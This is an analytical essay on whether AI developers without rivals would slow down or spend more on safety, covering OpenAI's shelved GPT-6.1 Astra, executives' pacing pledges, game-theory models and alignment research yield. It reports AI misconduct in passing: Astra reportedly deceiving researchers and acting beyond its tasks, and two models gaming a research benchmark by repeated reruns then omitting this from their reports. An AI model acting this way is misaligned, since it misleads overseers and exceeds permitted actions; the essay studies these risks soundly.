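On September 28, during that second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

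A company that gives up a finished, better model in a close race is accepting a real alignment tax, though its size is uncertain. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before, so it already had new products to sell. Customers would also have disliked an agent that ignored instructions and used apps without permission. The poor test results are the main explanation for why OpenAI gave up the model, but its commercial interests also partly favored that decision.

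Public pressure probably mattered too. Sixteen days earlier, Altman had publicly agreed with Anthropic's chief executive that developers should slow frontier AI development. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, had dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their calls would otherwise look like a bid for favourable regulation. It would have been embarrassing to release a model that had failed safety tests so soon afterwards.

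### What so few cases can establish

| Episode | Competitive position | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4 held back, 2022–23 | Few comparable public models | Room to wait, plus unfinished products |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Several close competitors | Rivalry, or the smaller benefit of acting alone |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | No lead it was confident of keeping | Rivalry, with weak regulation and unclear tests |
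| OpenAI's first pause, summer 2026 | Close race; Anthropic not pausing | An incident and Astra's measured capabilities |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Close race | An incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Close race; new models already on sale | Failed tests, with public pressure |

In these cases, rivalry best explains changes in what developers promised, while incidents and test results best explain changes in what they did. That may be because a promise covers years in which a rival could pull ahead, whereas a pause after an accident lasts weeks and the danger is plain. The pattern may also reflect which cases became public, since companies have good reason to announce that they postponed a launch for safety and to conceal that they dropped a week of testing because a competitor was about to launch.

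The six episodes show that costly caution can occur under close competition, since one clear case is enough to establish that. They cannot show how much more cautious OpenAI would have been without Anthropic, because they involve only two companies, and danger, public attention, new laws and competition all increased over the same period.

A better test would separate the effects of a developer's lead from those of its models' capability. Independent evaluators would need to record how far ahead the developer of each frontier model was, how long testing lasted, what problems the tests found, and which safeguards the developer waived or postponed. They could then compare models tested just after a rival's surprise launch with models tested at other times. Such a launch changes the pressure on a developer without changing how dangerous its own model is, so shorter testing afterward would be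 strong evidence that rivalry was the cause.

Such a study would need many models. Suppose testing takes 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. Researchers would need about 63 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-day cut at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 16 in each group to detect a ten-day cut.

Evaluators working inside the companies could start collecting this record now. Anthropic's policy could supply part of it, because the company must write a report if it ever justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' systems already make the world dangerous. The report must explain how Anthropic compared itself with its competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it. Such a report would be more direct evidence of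 race pressure than outsiders' inferences from launch dates.

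## What AI leaders say they would do if rivals slowed down

Every developer on record has had rivals, so their conduct is not direct evidence of what they would do without them. Journalists and protesters have asked AI leaders a similar question, whether they would slow down if everyone else did. Several have said yes, usually with conditions.

### Offers before September 2026

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, which commits it to stop competing if another safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first. OpenAI would then give way to the leading project, which would not have to slow down itself. Protesters quoted by the San Francisco news site SFist (2026) cited the commitment in March 2026.

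Later promises to stop depended on how dangerous a model was rather than on what rivals did. In August 2026, Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprinted a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders to AI executives that quoted three of these promises. Two were Anthropic's old pause pledge and OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical level. In the third, from 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. A developer that meant such a promise would keep it with or without rivals. But Anthropic withdrew its pledge in February 2026 and gave competitors as one of its reasons, which suggests that rivals mattered more than the wording implied.

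At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause "to give regulation time to catch up" if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he answered, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close. Shortages were holding the field back, and he said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that slower progress "may be a good thing".

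Amodei's offer at Davos had an easier condition. According to Stop The AI Race, a protest group, he said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. The remark is vague and reported second-hand, and it does not commit Anthropic to a pause. In March the group marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand that every chief executive publicly promise to pause if every other lab did. SFist pointed out that this would require every Chinese company to agree too. Because a single holdout would void the promise, an executive could make it with little risk of having to pause.

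In July, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September, 1,386 people had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers said that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it deliberately. They did not themselves promise to slow down. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

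The statement is good evidence that people inside these companies feel race pressure, because many signers see the decisions being made. It is weaker evidence of how much that pressure changes those decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement from their official accounts, according to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. On the same day, Altman told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

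OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon went further and called for slowing down before rivals had agreed to anything. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

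### Four leaders on one day

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Except for Anthropic's embedded evaluators, his plan depended on other companies and on governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

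By Berkowitz's timing, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" two and a half hours after it appeared. In his full reply, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same access. That evening Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

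The four leaders agreed to different things. Altman made one definite promise, about evaluators. Musk and Hassabis endorsed an argument without saying what their companies would do. In their replies, none of the three said how much slower his company would go, or which rivals would have to slow down first. Altman later said that the shift toward safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He also said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

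Amodei wrote that a slowdown among democracies is "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's. If US companies are nine months ahead, he expects Chinese projects to overtake them and endanger national security if they slow down together by more than about nine months. A longer lead leaves more room for safety work, which is one reason he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. An agreement among US companies would still leave them with Chinese rivals. In Gan's model, a 12-month limit on delay leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47%.

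### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Game theorists distinguish two situations in which someone might claim to prefer slowing down if rivals did. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and races only if it is not sure. A promise to slow down if others do can be sincere only in an assurance game.

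In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when one situation turns into the other. In their model, two countries each choose normal or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI first.

1. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets the smaller amount *B*.
2. If both choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one's chance falls to *x*.
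3. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and conflict.

If the rival goes slowly, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 1 − *x*. That gain is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but accelerating also causes the harm *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the harm, and an assurance game if the harm exceeds the gain. The table uses invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, which put the dividing line at *c* = 0.2 × 80 = 16.

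| Harm and own choice | Payoff if the rival goes slowly | Payoff if the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of 10, go slowly | 60 | 34 |
| Harm of 10, accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| Harm of 30, go slowly | 60 | 14 |
| Harm of 30, accelerate | 46 | 30 |

With a harm of 10, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. If the harm is 30, it does best by copying its rival. Going slowly while the rival accelerates is a mistake in both cases, because the model assumes that one reckless country causes the whole harm even if the other holds back.

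The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, applies similar reasoning to what AI leaders believe. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe system, *D* the badness of losing control of it, and *q* the probability of losing control, with a value of zero if nobody builds. Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. That is negative, and the race is an assurance game, when

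*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer that is sure its rival will hold back should be willing to stop once the risk of catastrophe reaches 10%. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because the developer can't lose to a rival that holds back. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they should be willing to stop if they were sure everyone else would.

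The formula's weak point is the ratio of *D* to *W*. A reader of the post objected that advanced AI might give the person in charge a vastly longer life, which could make winning nearly as good for them as a catastrophe is bad. If the two are equal, the threshold rises to 50%. The formula also compares building with not building at all, while the leaders are discussing how fast to build, and a developer could prefer a slower race but never agree to stop.

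Insiders and observers disagree about whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who wrote that the leading US companies feel locked into one, mainly with each other and less so with China. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who disagreed. Irving thought the danger was already great enough to justify any lab stopping alone, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for the others to stop. If he is right, a developer doesn't need assurance that its rivals will stop too. Mowshowitz was not yet ready to agree, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

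### Whether the leaders mean it

These statements can't establish whether AI leaders would slow down if their rivals did, because even a developer that intends to race gains when its rival slows down. In the table, a country that accelerates gets 16 points more if its rival goes slowly, whether the harm is 10 or 30. A leader would therefore call for a slowdown whether or not they planned to slow down themselves.

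David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, called the September proposals an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, made the charge in more detail. Analysts the newspaper interviewed argued that testing and auditing rules would turn the leaders' temporary advantage into a lasting barrier, since established companies can absorb the expense more easily than newcomers. One suspected that Anthropic wanted to present slower revenue growth as responsible leadership before it sold shares. The newspaper also listed Anthropic's recent contracts for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years.

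The contracts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that would slow down only if others did can be expected to keep buying chips until then, and it can use the chips to serve customers. Global Times also has an interest in the matter, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips and bring Chinese developers under similar limits. The argument about barriers is stronger because testing rules do burden small companies more, although a limit on the speed of frontier development would mostly affect the few companies working at the frontier.

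In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning the race, and Karpf thought that a leader should not be trusted to set the pace for everyone else, whether or not its worries were sincere.

Amodei defends himself by pointing to his record. He was working on AI risk by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he wrote in November that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged the record mixed because Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not.

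Accepting inspection is better evidence of a developer's intentions than calling for restraint, since a developer that planned to cheat would want to keep outsiders away. Abraham and colleagues also make verification a condition of cooperation, because in both games a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. According to Constantin, Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Altman promised to do the same, and outsiders can easily check whether evaluators get that access.

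### Anthropic's steps in November

OpenAI paused some of its training in August. On November 30, Anthropic announced its own voluntary steps and Amodei's proposals for legislation.

Anthropic's largest step was to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of the company's systems. The start moved from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The remaining step was the 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

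In Gan's three-way race, a developer that arrived six weeks late would lose about 3.8% of its value, compared with about 0.35% for a lone developer. Anthropic's loss could be much smaller, because its researchers can work on other things while they wait to train one model. Still, Anthropic accepted the delay without an accident to prompt it and without first getting a matching promise from a rival, which no player in either of RAND's games would do.

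The timing is some evidence against the theory that the talk of slowing down was preparation for the sale of shares. Anthropic had completed the sale by November 19, raising $81 billion, and took its most expensive step 11 days later, when it no longer needed an excuse to give new investors. But having just raised that much, it could also easily afford to wait six weeks.

On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He wrote that Anthropic can do more to move other companies toward better practices when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replied that a company can also set an example from second place. A six-week delay does not resolve the objection,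 because Anthropic still intends to train the model.

Altman published his own warning a few hours after Amodei's essay. He called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, but also called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

### From "if others do" to no others

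A developer that would really slow down if its rivals did must think the added safety is worth more than the chance to overtake them and its other losses from waiting combined. Without rivals, it would have no one to overtake, so it should be at least as willing to slow down if the danger and the other losses stayed the same.

RAND's model implies that even an insincere developer would slow down if it had no rivals. When the model is extended to a single developer, that developer is certain to get the 100 points, so accelerating can only lower its total by the harm it causes. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma breaks its promise in order to win, but a lone developer has no such reason because it has already won. The argument from competition therefore does not depend on leaders being honest about what they would do if rivals held back.

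This holds only if speed is worth little except for winning. Abraham and colleagues relax that assumption in a second version of the model, where countries earn income in every round until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the harm is 10, a country facing a slow rival also goes slowly only if doing so earns it at least 0.67 points a round more than accelerating would. By the same method, a lone developer goes slowly even if doing so earns it up to 1.1 points a round less. A lone developer is therefore easier to keep slow, but it would still accelerate for enough extra income. The model also leaves out any benefit of reaching AGI sooner, because the 10% chance is the same at either speed.

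In November, Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if Anthropic had no rivals. He cares about the benefits because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In September, he described "an extra year or two" as enough to reduce the risk greatly. Without rivals, Anthropic under Amodei would probably slow down, but his reasons suggest that it would not stop.

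Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By that reasoning, even a developer without rivals should not have slowed down then. Amodei's willingness to wait depends on what researchers could learn in the meantime as well as on what his rivals do.

If Sacks is right about the leaders' motives, their statements are very weak evidence of what a lone developer would do. A company that supports safety rules because they hold back competitors would no longer need them once the competitors were gone. The promises are also mostly about speed. Amodei described the embedded evaluators as part of a push to "redouble efforts" on safety and alignment, but a company could keep every promise made on September 12 without raising its safety share.

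## Whether more money and time would buy alignment

A developer that slows down gains time for safety work, and one that raises its safety budget gains staff and compute. But if nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people, a developer without rivals would not know how to use its spare money and time to align one. The term "alignment tax" would then be misleading, because it implies that a developer could align its system if it chose to spend enough.

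The strength of this objection depends on how close researchers are to a solution. When developers already have a method and know roughly what it costs, as with OpenAI's monitoring, money is enough. But developers with competitors also pay for inexpensive methods, such as the better kinds of refusal training, so removing competitors matters only when a known method is expensive.

In other cases the method does not exist yet, but researchers could find it. A developer can improve its chances by paying for experiments and waiting for the results, though it cannot buy the method at a fixed price. A lone developer probably has its largest advantage in these cases, because it can wait longer.

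There may also be no alignment method within reach, perhaps because researchers lack an idea that nobody knows how to look for. Extra staff would then produce more papers without making the system safer. Unlike a developer with competitors, a lone developer could still keep the system from being built by declining to build it. That would protect people for as long as the developer held back, but it would also mean giving up the system's benefits.

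Developers may not know which situation they are in. If a model behaves well in every test, its training may have aligned it, or may only have taught it what testers look for. Research that could distinguish these cases would be valuable even if it produced no new alignment method, because it would show the developer whether to go ahead.

### What a year of research is worth

Gan's takeoff model describes the situation in which researchers gradually find what they need. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety research that gets 5% of compute produces 0.086 units of knowledge a month. Having *S* units of knowledge multiplies the danger at any later level of capability by e^(−*S*). Twelve months of research add 12 × 0.086 = 1.03 units, which reduces later danger to e^(−1.03), or about 0.36, of what it would otherwise have been.

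Extra compute speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns. If *s* is the safety share, Gan multiplies the yield by

½ + ½√(*s*/5%)

Quadrupling the share to 20% therefore makes learning 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 times as fast. A year then adds 1.55 units and reduces later danger to about 0.21.

The table applies Gan's formulas to a pause at the start of the takeoff period. Total compute stays constant during the pause, and afterwards the developer goes ahead at full speed with the usual 5% safety share.

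| Length of pause | Safety share during the pause | Later danger that remains | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 75% |
| 12 months | 5% | 36% | 40% |
| 12 months | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| 12 months | 100% | 6% | 9% |
| 24 months | 5% | 13% | 18% |
| 36 months | 5% | 5% | 8% |

A developer would learn more by devoting 5% of its compute to safety research for two years than by devoting 20% for one year, and it would use half as much safety compute. To learn as much in one year as in two at 5%, it would have to raise the share to 45%. It could not learn three years' worth in one year, because even if it used all its compute for safety research, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast as at 5%.

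Gan fitted the yield to the AI Futures Project's judgement, so these figures are not evidence that safety research works this well. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

### Why waiting differs from spending

Spending cannot fully replace time. Some research has to happen in order, so a team that needs the result of one experiment to design the next gains little by running ten at once. Developers also learn from watching how people use a released model, which takes months however many chips they own.

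Waiting also prolongs exposure to the existing model, which poses a tiny danger at the start of Gan's takeoff period and a large one near the end. After month 15.9 of 18, a pause with the usual safety share adds more danger than it removes. Spending more on safety during the pause makes waiting useful for longer. If the developer moves its capability compute into safety research, pausing helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers instead, pausing stops helping at month 14.8.

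By the same formulas, even an endless pause at the start would leave a 2.7% probability of catastrophe if 5% of compute went to safety research, because the existing model could cause a catastrophe before researchers had learned enough. If all compute went to safety research, an endless pause would still leave a 1% probability.

The same amount of safety compute can reduce danger more if a developer takes it from capability research instead of from customers. Either source adds the same knowledge, but taking compute from capability research also delays more dangerous models. In one calculation by Gan, that delay means the compute removes 25% more danger. Amodei made the same distinction in September, when he argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

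Waiting can also make it easier to spend on safety. If compute doubles every six months, a developer that starts a year late has four times as much compute. It can follow its original capability schedule a year late with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety or customers.

But pausing one activity may delay dangerous capabilities very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run. Because Anthropic's other research would continue, the AI Futures Project's model predicted that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thought this somewhat too low. At Gan's yield, three days of safety research remove less than 1% of later danger. A lone developer that postponed training runs but kept improving its methods could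 also gain little time.

### If research achieves less

Gan also varies the yield while keeping everything else the same. The table's figures for a lone developer again assume that it would make the same choice as three coordinating developers.

| Yield compared with the main scenario | Probability of catastrophe, three racing developers | Probability of catastrophe, lone developer (extrapolated) |
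|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 89% | 7.4% |
| The same | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 59% | 4.3% |
| Twice | 44% | 3.5% |

The lone developer does far better in every row, because it can make up for less productive research by waiting longer. But the lowest yield in the table is three quarters of the original. If the yield were zero, delay would only add exposure. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were still 75%, a year's pause at the start would raise it to at most 76%. Neither racing developers nor a lone one would have a reason to slow down on the way to the most capable system, and Gan's racing hurdle would make no difference. Fudenberg and Koh's model excludes this possibility, because its safety threshold rises at a fixed speed.

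A low but positive yield could require extraordinary patience. Gan works out how much safety knowledge a developer would need to keep the danger from its final model below about 5% a month:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model is about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
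3. If the research is only a tenth as productive, it takes at least 172 months, or more than 14 years.

Gan allows a developer with a rival behind it a total of 30 months. That is too short if research is less than 57% as productive as in the main scenario. A lone developer has no such deadline, but it would still need someone to fund 14 years of research while none of its compute served customers.

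Waiting also achieves less if lessons from today's models do not apply to stronger ones. Suppose a developer pauses for a year at the start and moves its capability compute into safety research. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15% if all the knowledge stays useful, but only to 31% if half of it is lost by the time the most capable model arrives. If stronger models also make safety research up to three times as productive, a developer could pause too early as well as too late. The best time to pause is then month 9.2, which lowers the probability to 27%.

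A lone developer would have to decide without knowing how well safety research works. Suppose it thinks the research is equally likely to work as well as in Gan's main scenario or not at all. Waiting might reduce the probability of catastrophe to 6% if the research works, but the probability would stay at 75% or more if it does not, for an average of at least 40%. To do much better, the developer would have to find out whether the research works and be willing to stop if it does not.

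### How far away a solution is

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think researchers are nowhere near solving alignment. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so they do not understand what they have made. A method that seems to work on weak systems may fail on the first one powerful enough to resist correction, and people may not get a second try.

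In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He doubted that money could quickly buy the knowledge in that textbook. He argued that paying brilliant scientists from other fields $5 million each would not reliably produce good alignment work, partly because they had proved themselves in fields where it is easy to tell good results from bad. His earlier estimate that alignment adds at least 50% to a project's length is consistent with this, because it compared two projects that already had the same ideas.

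Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. By their reasoning, a lone developer that went ahead with current methods would be about as dangerous as a competing one, however large its safety budget.

Christiano is more hopeful about research. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepted that AI might well take control from people permanently. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then, and that AI systems could advance alignment research before they became capable of overpowering humanity. If he is right, more time and more compute can both lead to progress. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, which Gan's calculations represent as the fraction of knowledge that survives.

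Amodei puts even more weight on what developers do. In November he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

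Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it more than argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the danger much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he considers even the standards Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

OpenAI showed both carelessness and ignorance in 2026. It knew how to build much of the isolation and monitoring that could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and more careful work would fix problems of that kind. But it does not yet know how to produce a full safety case. That requires discoveries as well as careful work, and success with today's models is weak evidence that developers will make those discoveries in time.

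Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how long the discoveries would take. Amodei thinks another year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up safety research. At Gan's yield, two years of research remove 87% of later danger. If the yield were a quarter as large, the same reduction would take eight years.

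A leading company might be able to delay for two years if its lead were long enough, but it could hardly delay for eight. A developer without rivals could, so the advantage of having no rivals grows as the research takes longer. If the research can never succeed, the only advantage left is that the developer can choose not to build the AI.

### Turning compute into research

Money would buy alignment research more directly if AI systems could do the work, because developers would then need chips and electricity instead of scarce researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives alignment as one reason for automating AI research, since an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. In September the company said it already had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims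 to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

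So developers can already turn compute into useful research work, but the agents still need people. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, it would finish the project without help about 2% of the time. If failures are easy to spot, a person can make the success rate much higher by having the agent retry each failed task.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder problem that Epoch AI set for two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The researchers chose SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each was given a standard starting method and 3,000 hours of processor time, and had to invent, test and improve its own technique without internet access.

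GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. After the researchers adjusted for this, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still did not match its result. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it.

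The models' reports are a more serious problem for alignment research. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report barely mentioned the repeated runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers found the problem because they could compare scores and read the models' records. Alignment researchers have no agreed way to score the safety of a much stronger system, so a similar exaggeration could be harder to catch and more dangerous if believed. Recent models are also harder to oversee.

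This is one test based on one technique, and Owen and Bye expect the results to improve quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that the abilities models need for AI research were advancing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newer models still fall short on some ordinary work. Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

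Developers can use better research agents to build more capable models as well as to work on safety, so better agents would not necessarily give safety an advantage. If agents made both kinds of research twice as fast, each dangerous capability would arrive in half the time, and researchers would know no more about safety when it did. A lone developer could assign most of its agents to safety without being overtaken, and take as long as it needed to check their results. But neither would help much if people could not tell a real solution from one that only looked convincing.

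## Reasons a lone developer might not raise its safety share

Formal models predict that a lone developer would be careful, but most of them include few reasons to hurry other than competition. A real project would have owners, officials and customers who want results. It would also lose whatever its competitors had contributed to safety.

### The case for a single project

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published both a case for a single project and a case against one. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes that a group of democratic countries develop AGI together, in a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. Member countries would ban frontier training outside the project. This monopoly would give the project "breathing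 space" to slow down once AI begins to accelerate AI research, and even pauses of a few months could be very valuable. The project could also develop useful, less dangerous capabilities first, and would find it easier to secure its model weights.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether governments should create such a project, but identifies a further advantage of one. A single government project could adopt one set of danger thresholds at which it would pause and keep to them, without needing an exception like Anthropic's for when rivals are less careful.

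### What a developer loses with its competitors

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson make a best guess that merging the Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power, though they call this guess very uncertain. They also give reasons why a merger might improve safety less than its supporters expect.

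One reason is that teams inside a single project would still compete for chips, staff and credit, and OpenAI's Superalignment team showed how badly a safety team can do when they do. Forethought's international project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. If it hired two, they might compete for the next contract much as they now compete for customers. A charter could prevent this by requiring a single contractor and giving safety researchers their own allocation of compute.

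Competitors also scrutinise each other's systems, since they have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it. Hastings-Woodhouse would partly replace this scrutiny with an internal audit team and a formal channel for dissent, in which a stand-in argues the case so that the objector can stay anonymous. Auditors inside the project would see far more than a competitor can, but they would have less to gain by exposing malpractice.

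A lone developer would also lose a reputational incentive to invest in safety. Companies publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their competitors, and they make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A charter could require a lone developer to publish its safety research, but could not give it the same reason to do more. Hadshar and Davidson suggest letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. That would preserve some reward for the kinds of safety customers notice, though not for care in training the underlying model. They consider all such arrangements weaker than real competition, because the arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival" and therefore easier to abandon.

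Readers who commented on the essay disagreed about how much competition encourages safety. One saw no race to the top, saying that companies had shared little safety research that was useful in products, some had no safety policy, and customers had hardly reacted when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. The reply was that customers had no selfish reason to care yet, but would care if an AI system might steal from them, and could rely on a regulator to judge the technical evidence. In a later comment, a reader noted that they and many others had switched to more capable models that lied to them. If customers reward honesty so weakly, a developer that lost its competitors would lose little of its incentive to make its models honest.

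### More chances to fail and more chances to succeed

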